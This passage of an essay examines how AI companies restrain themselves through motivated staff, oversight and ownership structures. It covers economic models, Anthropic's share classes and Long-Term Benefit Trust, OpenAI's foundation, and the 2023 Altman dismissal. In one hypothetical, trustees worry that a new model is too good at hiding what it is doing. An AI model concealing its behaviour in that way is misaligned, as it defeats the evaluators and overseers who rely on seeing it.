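*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, by Besley and Ghatak, makes the argument more precise with an economic model. An employer hires someone for a project that will either succeed or fail. The employee's effort $e$ is the probability of success. It costs the employee $e^2/2$, and the employer can't observe it. Success is worth $\pi$ to the employer. The employee gets a fixed wage, plus a bonus $b$ if the project succeeds. An employee who cares about the mission also gets satisfaction worth $\theta$ from success.

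The employee chooses the effort that maximises $e(b+\theta) - e^2/2$, which gives

$$e = b + \theta$$

A dollar's worth of motivation therefore produces as much effort as a dollar of bonus, and the employer doesn't have to pay for it. The employer picks the bonus that maximises $(\pi - b)(b + \theta)$. If the employee has no good alternative elsewhere, the answer is

$$b^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\pi - \theta}{2}\right)$$

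An employee who cares about success at least as much as the employer does should get no bonus at all.

The result changes when the employee has a good outside option. The employer then has to offer enough to keep the employee, and the bonus becomes

$$b^* = \sqrt{2(\bar{u} - w)} - \theta$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the value of the outside option and $w$ the fixed wage. Substituting this into the first equation makes $\theta$ cancel out, so effort depends only on the outside option.

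Suppose success is worth $600,000 to the company. One employee doesn't care about the mission, and another values its success at $200,000. Effort costs are measured in millions of dollars, and the good outside option is worth $125,000 more than the fixed wage.

| | Indifferent employee | Employee who shares the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Poor outside option: bonus | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Poor outside option: chance of success | 30% | 40% |
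| Good outside option: bonus | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Good outside option: chance of success | 50% | 50% |

If an employee has poor job options elsewhere, the company pays a smaller bonus and gets more effort. It saves $200,000 on the bonus when the employee has good options, but gets no extra effort. Leading AI researchers can easily find work at a competitor, so the lower half of the table probably describes them better. A shared mission still helps the company in that case, because the company can keep people without matching every rival's offer.

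These people may work towards different outcomes. In the model, $\theta$ is the satisfaction of seeing the project succeed. A researcher who joined to cure diseases may see success as launching a more capable AI model soon, while a colleague who joined to prevent a catastrophe may see it as finding the flaw that stops the launch. Both would describe themselves as driven by the mission. Besley and Ghatak allow for this by giving people different missions, and they find that, other things equal, employees whose mission matches their employer's work harder for smaller bonuses. A company that wants caution therefore has to recruit people who care about caution in particular, not just people who are enthusiastic about AI.

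They also warn that close matching makes an organisation resist change. That is normally a drawback, but it could be useful in a company whose investors want it to become less careful.

### What checking does to willing people

If supervision didn't affect motivation, a company could hire people who care and also monitor them heavily. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether it does in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their laboratory game, an agent had 120 points and could pass some to a principal, who received two points for each one passed. Beforehand, the principal could either leave the agent free to choose the amount or impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free, so a principal who expected selfishness should always impose the minimum.

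Most principals left the agent free, and on average they did better by doing so. When principals could require a minimum of 5 points, agents gave about 25 points if the principal left them free and about 12 if the principal imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 20, the gap almost disappeared, because the minimum forced the least generous agents to give a sizable amount.

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner then repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants, in *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012). They again found that some agents gave less when controlled, but this loss was usually smaller than what the principal gained by forcing selfish agents to give something. The repetitions suggest that control usually doesn't backfire on balance, though the original experiment shows that it can.

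The reaction also seems to depend on who imposes the control. When Falk and Kosfeld had the experimenters set the minimum, agents gave more than when the principal chose to impose the same minimum. People apparently resented the principal's distrust more than the limit itself. If that carries over to companies, a law that applies to every developer should damage goodwill less than a chief executive who starts monitoring the safety team.

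Field evidence comes from two surveys, summarized by NYU Stern, in which the psychologist Tom Tyler and the management scholar Steven Blader compared two explanations of why employees follow rules. One is that employees expect their employer to catch and punish them if they don't. The other is that they think the company's authority is legitimate and that its values match their own.

In one study, Tyler and Blader surveyed 540 employees of a division of a multinational bank, who had worked there for 13 years on average. They asked the employees, in confidence, how often they followed policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they broke rules. Legitimacy and shared values predicted the answers better than the prospect of detection and punishment did.

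The second survey covered employees in many industries across the United States. It also included supervisors' ratings for many of them, because people may overstate their own good conduct. In the employees' own reports, shared values and legitimacy again had more influence than detection and punishment on whether people broke rules and whether they followed them when unobserved. But detection and punishment had more influence on ordinary compliance.

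That split fits Ouchi's theory rather well. Monitoring works best on conduct that a supervisor can see, while values matter most when nobody is looking, as when a tester decides whether to investigate an odd result.

Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, cites an estimate that incentives at work account for only about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour. This is limited evidence against formal controls. Everyone in a bank already works under supervision and can lose their job for misconduct, so a survey there can compare somewhat stricter and somewhat looser supervision but can't show what would happen without any.

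These surveys also measure how well people follow rules, so they provide little evidence about a company that tries to do without rules. *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry, 2018) reports that people also follow rules more when the rules are formal and consistent. The evidence supports using shared purpose to make rules work much more than it supports using shared purpose to replace them.

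Tyler found that employees' values depended mainly on whether they thought their company's procedures were fair. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is therefore more serious than the loss of three people, because employees who think the dismissals were unfair have less reason to regard the company's rules as legitimate.

### Purpose and company performance

A company that relies on shared purpose also has to survive in the market. In *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019) examined whether employees' sense of purpose is associated with better financial results. They used 456,666 survey responses from 429 listed American companies between 2006 and 2011. They measured purpose by averaging answers to four questions, on topics such as pride in the company and whether work was more than "just a job". They surveyed employees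 to avoid relying on companies' own mission statements.

Purpose on its own had no positive link with return on assets or market value. The researchers then looked at which other answers tended to accompany purpose, and found two kinds of purposeful company. In one, employees also reported camaraderie, saying for instance that work was fun and felt like a family. In the other, they reported clarity, saying that managers knew where the company was going and made their expectations plain.

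Only purpose combined with clarity was associated with better performance. Moving from the bottom tenth of companies to the top tenth on this measure was associated with a 3.8% increase in return on assets, in a sample where the average return was 10%. That link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the previous year's return, but the link with market value remained. A portfolio of the companies with high purpose and clarity beat the market by up to 7.6% a year after adjusting for risk.

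Gartenberg and colleagues describe this only as an association. The companies they studied had all applied for a place on *Fortune* magazine's list of the best employers, so they were probably better run than most. The study also measured financial success, not safety. But it does counter the claim that a company must lose money by having a mission beyond profit.

The results by rank may matter more for AI companies. Senior executives reported the strongest sense of purpose, but purpose was linked to performance only among middle managers and salaried professionals. IESE Insight suggests this is because executives have stock options and hourly workers have detailed contracts, while the people in between have neither and work partly for meaning. Researchers at a frontier developer are salaried professionals, but many also own shares that could make them rich, so the explanation fits them less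 well.

### How AI companies practise it

Ouchi describes two ways to get people who share an aim. A company can select those who already have it, which takes longer and costs more, or it can hire more widely and train people to share it. Anthropic began with an extreme form of selection. Its seven co-founders, who had all worked at or with OpenAI, chose each other.

The company now presents those founders as a safeguard. Its October 2026 stock market filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and gives them 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Investors who buy shares are trusting these seven people to keep caring about the mission once the company is worth an expected $1.5 trillion.

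There is a reasonable case for the claim. The founders have worked on the mission since the company's first day, and a director from another industry would need years to learn what they know. But Gartenberg and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of purpose are found further down the company, and the founders' conviction doesn't prove that several layers of managers share it. The filing also includes plans for the time after most of the founders have left, so Anthropic evidently doesn't expect their stewardship to last forever.

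Selection can also remove the people who care most about one part of a company's mission. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, reports that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the company replaced the board that had dismissed Altman. When such people leave, the remaining staff agree with each other more, so a survey might show a stronger shared purpose even though the purpose had changed.

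Employees who care also need a way to report problems. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation and a route for taking reports to the board. It also said the company would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. These written rules depend on employees' motives in a way that an audit doesn't. A reporting channel is used only if an employee decides that a problem is worth the trouble of reporting, whereas an auditor looks for problems even if no one has complained.

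### Professional mission and legal protection

Government offers an example of purpose working alongside formal protection. Caputo, writing for the legal site Lawfare, looks at independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates. A president who controlled it directly could overheat the economy before every election. The law makes such control difficult because the Federal Reserve's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the agency funds itself from interest on government securities.

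Caputo attributes the agencies' independence to these protections together with a culture of professional mission. Both would be needed, because job security allows an official to resist pressure but doesn't give them a reason to. A sense of mission provides that reason, but without job security the president can replace the official with someone more agreeable.

He would apply the same combination inside AI companies. The board would approve appointments to the safety teams, managers could not freely remove their members, and a separate fund would pay them even if the company stopped growing. He accepts that this would slow decisions. He wanted to protect OpenAI's preparedness team, among others, and the disputed report that the company disbanded it in 2026 illustrates the problem he had in mind.

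This supports a modest version of the case for shared purpose. Caputo thinks AI companies would need outside regulation even with his reforms. His comparison is also slightly too favorable to them, because central bankers belong to a profession that has agreed for decades on what good work looks like. AI safety researchers have had much less time to reach that kind of agreement.

### Objections

Shared belief can turn into groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in the 1970s. One of his examples was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

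In an AI company, the most dangerous shared belief may be that the company is more responsible than its competitors. If it is, staying ahead of them serves the mission, and so does nearly every launch. An employee who wants to delay a model then seems to be helping less careful competitors win. This can happen even when everyone is sincere. Aghion and Tirole's model adds to the worry because it predicts that a board checks management less when it thinks management shares its aims.

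Defenders can reply that people can share a mission without always agreeing, and that finding a flaw in a colleague's safety argument can be part of the job. The two kinds of purposeful company that Gartenberg and colleagues identified were only weakly correlated (0.16), which is some evidence that a company can have a clear purpose without feeling like a family. Janis also proposed remedies, such as having leaders hold back their opinions at first, invite outside experts and assign someone to argue the other side. These seem sensible, but they are procedures, so a company that adopts them is relying partly on formal controls.

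Another danger is that people become loyal to a leader rather than to the mission. Ouchi distinguishes employees who believe in an aim for its own sake from those who adopt it because they admire a person or a group. He thinks training mostly produces the second kind, at least at first. The two kinds behave alike until the leader and the mission conflict. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, its directors believed that he was endangering the mission, but most of the staff backed him. Some of them surely thought that he served the mission better than the board did, but it is very hard for outsiders to distinguish that motive from personal loyalty or concern about the value of their shares.

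Tyler's research doesn't help here, because he assumes that a company's leaders want their employees to follow the rules. He explicitly excludes leaders who create an unethical climate for their own gain. An employee who shares such a leader's values will willingly help with the wrongdoing. The best protection is probably to hire people whose standards come from outside the company, as a doctor's do, so that they can hold the leader to those standards.

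Finally, outsiders can't see a shared purpose. Ouchi regards this partly as the outsider's problem. He describes eager young managers who see no controls in a company, start installing some, and interfere with the informal ones that were already working. A regulator could make the same mistake. But the public can't tell whether a company has informal controls or none at all.

A company can offer evidence that it means what it says by giving up money. Gartenberg and colleagues mention that the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes, a business worth billions of dollars, to show that it was serious about health. Shelving a finished model is similar evidence, and it is stronger if the company explains the decision in enough detail for outsiders to rule out a commercial motive, such as expecting customers to dislike the model.

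Competitors need this evidence as much as the public does. A developer that would slow down if others did has to know whether they have, and their staff's sincerity is a poor guide to that. Professional norms shared across companies could help, but they are harder to enforce in AI than in medicine, where a doctor who breaks them can lose a licence. AI researchers need no licence, so one who hides a result can lose a job and a reputation but not the right to work in the field.

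## The case for writing the mission into ownership

A cautious research team and a strict safety committee both depend on who runs the company. A new chief executive can reorganise the team, and a new board can often rewrite the committee's rules. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders choose the board, so anyone who wants the caution to last has reason to care who holds the votes.

Supporters of the third view want a mission guardian to control the board. A mission guardian is a person or body that has no duty to maximise returns and can override investors to protect the company's mission. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one.

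The argument for a guardian is largely that the other two approaches have gaps. American legislators have given regulators little power to stop a release, and competition can push a company to loosen its own rules. Shared values are hard to pass on to thousands of new employees. A charter right to elect directors is harder to remove than a company policy. It also covers situations nobody foresaw, because directors can refuse a launch or replace the chief executive without showing that a model crossed a written threshold. Directors are also entitled to see the company's records, while an outside regulator often has to negotiate for access.

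But a guardian can't restrain the company's competitors, and it may judge badly. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, calls the choice of Anthropic's guardians "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. The offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, Anthropic (2026) announced the next day. People who bought them got a claim on the company's profits and very little say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed in October, divides money and votes among five classes of stock:

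| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
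| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% and the trust's four board seats are separate powers, not shares of one vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders have a majority on general shareholder proposals, and the trust has no vote on them. The founders' majority also fills the other three board seats, but it has no part in electing the trust's directors.

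The trust has room for five trustees and had four when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a board committee, and they can renew their one-year terms indefinitely. Anthropic says the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

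The trust gained its board seats in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four directors, a majority of the board. One of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

The trust can also lose its majority through a vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the directors in office that October. The trust had chosen three and left its fourth seat empty, while shareholders had chosen the other three, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force, so if the trust's three directors had opposed a launch and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei would have decided.

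The founders' Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how much new stock the company issues. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders left for 90 days, so five would have to leave.

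Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of his or her stake. Without the Class F share, a founder who kept that pledge would give up votes along with the money.

Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once commonly used staggered terms like these to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one annual meeting.

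Class N stock separates ownership from control in the opposite way, because its holders own part of the company but cannot use the stock to vote for directors. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% in this form, before a small dilution from extra shares. The shares generally become voting Class A stock when a buyer with no ties to the holder acquires them. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds roughly another 5% of the company as Class N stock, worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

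### Who can overrule the trust

An override clause lets a large majority of shareholders remove or disempower mission guardians. People also call it a failsafe or, more critically, a kill switch. Anthropic's trust has had one from the start. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's designers wrote that the clause protects stockholders' interests. The required majority was to rise over time, because the company would need to commit itself more firmly as its technology became more powerful.

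Before the listing, the reported threshold was 85%, so anyone who controlled more than 15% of the relevant votes could block a change. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so they would have needed few allies to protect a trust they supported.

The charter in force before the listing gave shareholders no way to override the trust. It let the company convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares, but loops found that this required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to come from the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic made public only with its October filing.

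The listing seems to have changed who can use that power. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders can't assemble a majority of any size without the founders in any vote that counts the Class F share. So a clause that its designers described as a protection for stockholders now looks more useful to the founders, if the employees agree with them.

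The employees' role fits Anthropic's earlier plan. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that their special shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

Even if the trust isn't removed, it could be ignored. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that shareholders who want a court to enforce the trust agreement need at least 10% of the voting power, not counting the trustees' and founders' special shares. They must have held that stake for a year and must keep it throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price, it would be worth tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google presumably couldn't count their Class N shares towards it.

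The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, so the trust can defend itself. But if the trustees gave in to pressure, hardly anyone outside could object in court. Suing over Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation requires holding far less stock now that its shares are listed. The threshold is $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

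### A clash between the trust and the founders

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would put it well ahead of OpenAI. The model crosses none of the company's written limits, but the trustees hear about the test results and think the model is too good at hiding what it is doing. Amodei and most of the other founders want to release it next week.

The trustees can't order a delay, because the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate. But if the case for release relies heavily on the claim that the model adds little to the risks other developers already impose, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The founders would therefore have good reason to argue for release on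 other grounds.

Otherwise the trust has to work through the board. If the trust's four directors all agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three and stop the launch. But they owe their duties to the company, not the trust, and may think the trustees are wrong. The trust can then replace them. Finding qualified people who oppose the launch and are willing to serve could easily take longer than a week, and one of the four appointments needs the additional approval.

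Suppose the trust appoints a new board majority in time, and that majority votes to hold the model back. It can dismiss Amodei as chief executive if he refuses. The founders can use their 50.1% to keep allies in the other three seats, but they would still lose every vote four to three. Their remaining formal option would be to overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right about the clause, they would need the employees' support to do that, so the employees would in effect settle the dispute.

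The founders could also resign. If enough of them left, the Class F share would disappear, which would formally strengthen the trust. Mowshowitz says the trust would then run the company, but the company might have just lost its leaders and many of the people loyal to them.

Money would be less of a problem, at least at first. Sharma suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, or around $17 billion for every 90 days. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it could pay those bills for well over a year even with no revenue, and delaying a single model would cost it only part of its revenue.

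Speed matters more, because the trust would be in a stronger position in a dispute lasting months than in one over a launch a week away. It could improve its chances by filling empty board seats promptly and asking its directors, before any dispute, what would make them stop a release.

### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company, but its power to appoint and remove every director doesn't depend on the size of that stake. This gives it more control over the board than Anthropic's trust has, since the trust can appoint and remove four of seven directors.

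An agreement with California's attorney general records that right, along with the safety committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI's structure therefore has a protection that Anthropic's lacks, because a public official is a party to the agreement. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants.

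The two guardians compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Stake in the company's profits | None | 26% |
| Overlap with the company's board | A separate body | Nearly the same people |
| Who could weaken its powers | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agreed to change the terms |

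The overlap between the boards of OpenAI's foundation and its company is the biggest weakness in OpenAI's design. A foundation director who thought the company was taking too many risks would have to persuade colleagues to overrule or even remove themselves, and to judge decisions they had helped make. Two foundation directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, have no vote on the company's board. Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer, which is useful because he can hear how its directors justify a launch without having approved it himself. But two people can't outvote the rest of the foundation's board.

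The foundation's stake also gives it a reason to favour launches. Every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value makes the foundation $26 billion richer. It can spend that money on charitable work, so its directors can sincerely believe that a profitable launch serves the mission. Aprill says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI's foundation has more formal authority than Anthropic's trust, but Anthropic's trustees have less reason to want any particular launch. Neither company has given full control of its board to a body that gains nothing from the company's growth.

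### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, criticises both companies' designs for doing too little to prevent amoral drift, the gradual loss of a company's social commitments under market pressure. The chapter takes the idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that a company can drift this way even when its shareholders care about the harm it does.

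In a simplified version of their argument, a company worth $10 billion has 10,000 shareholders, each with $1 million of stock. It could sell a harmful product that would raise its value by $1 billion but do $3 billion of damage to other people. Each shareholder would gain $100,000. Suppose each cares only a little about harm to strangers, counting a dollar of it as one cent of personal loss.

If the shareholders vote on the product, they reject it. A vote matters only when it is decisive, and a shareholder who casts the decisive vote against the product gives up $100,000 to prevent harm that they count as a $30 million loss.

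Now a buyer who plans to sell the product offers $10.5 billion for the whole company. Each shareholder can make $50,000 by selling. Let $p$ be the chance that one person's refusal stops the takeover, $\lambda$ the weight that person gives to harm to others, $h$ the harm and $g$ the gain from selling. The shareholder refuses only if

$$p\,\lambda\,h > g$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the left side is $30,000, so the shareholder sells. All the others do too, and the company makes a product that they all would have voted against.

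A mission guardian blocks this route. Nobody can take over Anthropic by buying up Class A shares, because together they carry only 49.9% of the general vote and no vote on the trust's directors. The Harvard chapter objects that pressure for profit still comes from superstakeholders, who are employees, suppliers or partners with a large stake in a company's future profits and the power to press for them. If the company can't operate without them, they have this power even without votes.

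Anthropic's finances show how uneven the stakes are. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion. If the trust blocked a launch and the shares fell by 10%, Amazon would lose about $20 billion. Each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, though most of that money is already pledged to charity. An employee with $5 million of stock would lose $500,000. The trustees would lose nothing, so they may be willing to block the launch, and everyone else might unite against them.

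Suppliers have more to bargain with than their shares. Anthropic can still request up to $10 billion in promised financing from Google, subject to conditions. The chipmaker AMD will buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's hardware. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and now owns about $1 billion of shares. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their non-voting stock doesn't, but cautions that this isn't evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

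Anthropic's designers have partly addressed this problem. Class N keeps the largest suppliers out of board elections, and the founders' pledges reduce how much they could personally gain from a launch. The money the company raised in November also makes it less dependent on any one backer for a while. But employees still hold special shares that give them a say over some of the company's protections, along with ordinary shares that give them a reason to want those protections relaxed. Their votes would probably depend on shared purpose, which the ownership structure was supposed to make less necessary.

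### Guardians with too much power

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that guardians can instead do too much, and can harm the mission as well as investors.

A guardian who blocks a safe and useful product loses no money, and investors may have no way to remove the guardian afterwards. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares. If they expect a 1-in-20 chance each year of a mistaken veto that destroys a fifth of the company's value, they should expect to lose 1% of that value a year, or $14 billion for a company the size of Anthropic. The company then has less money for computing power and safety research, and it may fall behind developers with no guardian at all. A guardian can also misunderstand the mission, or use a vague one to pursue a personal cause.

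For this reason they think Anthropic's design is better than OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the difference was Anthropic's override clause, which allowed a supermajority of investors to terminate the trust. Guardians who know that a supermajority can remove them have a reason to explain themselves and save their vetoes for serious cases.

A guardian is meant to stop launches that are profitable for shareholders only because other people would bear most of the damage. However, shareholders who care only about their returns would vote to remove a guardian who did so. A very high voting threshold for removal protects the guardian only if enough voters care about something besides the share price.

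The listing has also weakened the reason for preferring Anthropic. If the founders and employees now control the override, outside investors can't use it by themselves to stop a reckless trust. They have to hope that the founders, who own far more stock than any trustee, will step in when a veto makes no sense. That may work well for investors, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants the trust to restrain the founders.

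### The few cases so far

Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 supports both criticisms. OpenAI's board had full legal authority and still lost to employees and investors, much as the Harvard chapter would predict. But it had also put a valuable company at risk without persuading its staff or the public that it had good reason, the kind of conduct that worries Fried and Reiter. Whether the dismissal was justified is still in dispute, so it is unclear whether Altman's return was a failure of the board's oversight or a correction of the board's mistake.

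There are few other examples. The independent board of Ben & Jerry's fought its parent company, Unilever, over the ice cream maker's social mission, so guardians do sometimes defend a mission against an owner's interests. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained count a little against both criticisms, since the committee used its power and the company carried on. But a guardian's power matters most when a delay would seriously hurt the company, and these delays may not have. Anthropic's trust is not publicly known to have removed a director against the founders' wishes.

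Investors' behaviour gives Fried and Reiter's argument less support than they might have hoped. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 the day after they began trading, 7% above the offer price, even though the filing warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of shareholder votes. American investors in general have not done badly from shares with weak voting rights either. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

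This is indirect evidence, because most of those companies gave the extra votes to founders, who profit when the shares rise. A trustee with no shares lacks that incentive. Anthropic has both kinds of controller, and its investors may have been counting on the founders to restrain the trust.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of the four trustees made a career in AI research. This should reassure investors who fear overzealous trustees, but it makes the concern raised in the Harvard chapter more serious, because trustees who can't judge a model's test results for themselves have to rely on people who work for the founders. Appointing an experienced AI safety researcher to the vacant fifth seat would reduce that reliance, and one trustee among five could not impose an eccentric view on the others.

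The trust's designers called it a "modest experiment" in 2023 and did not claim to have solved these problems. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust fails. According to the filing, as reported by KSL, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share. That is a much weaker safeguard than the trust, because the law gives directors so much freedom in weighing public benefit against profit.

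OpenAI may provide the next evidence when it tries to list its own shares. One critic of its structure told Fortune that if the foundation's control made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Anthropic's successful listing makes such a request harder to justify. OpenAI could answer that the cases differ, because Anthropic's investors accepted a guardian that the founders and employees can overrule, and OpenAI's foundation can't be overruled that way.

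## When employees can reverse a board's decision

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive if it judged that the mission required it, and nobody had the legal power to overrule the board. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and by the following Tuesday night he had his job back.

### Five days in November

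The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever later testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would make the board's discussions "disappear", according to testimony quoted by Marketing AI Institute.

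On Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over the next day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to GeekWire, which reconstructed the week from court exhibits.

In its public explanation on Friday, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as president, but he and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned within hours.

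On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and anyone who followed him, with papers ready to file on Monday morning. Hiring all of OpenAI's staff and matching the shares they would leave behind would have cost roughly $25 billion. GeekWire reports that Microsoft made this estimate and Nadella confirmed it, while Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributes it to one of OpenAI's co-founders. The average for some 770 employees would have been about $32 million each, though individual amounts would have varied enormously.

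That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging OpenAI and Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner has publicly denied setting up the call and disputes that the others supported a merger. In her own testimony, she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (reported in Lopatto, 2026).

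On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Murati had already texted Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", according to The Verge (2026). That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. At one meeting during the crisis, executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said they would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

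The staff letter followed on Monday 20 November, and Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures out of roughly 770 employees. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* later reported more than 700. A Bloomberg Law article reposted by Rutgers puts the share at almost 95%.

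The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They said they would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned (quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). Many of them also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was then arranging to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

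On Tuesday Altman negotiated his return while texting Microsoft's executives about who should sit on the new board. They objected to some names and suggested others. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, answered "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. GeekWire reported her name when the court released an unredacted version of the texts in 2026. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion, that he himself had objected to Greene because of her ties to a competitor, and that the board could have ignored him. McCauley had the impression that Nadella wanted the old leadership back. Nadella denied demanding this, People Matters reports.

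The two sides settled that night, early on Wednesday 22 November Eastern time. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and the new directors agreed to investigate the dismissal. So the old board won some concessions in return for reinstating Altman, though he was back on the board by March 2024.

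### What came out later

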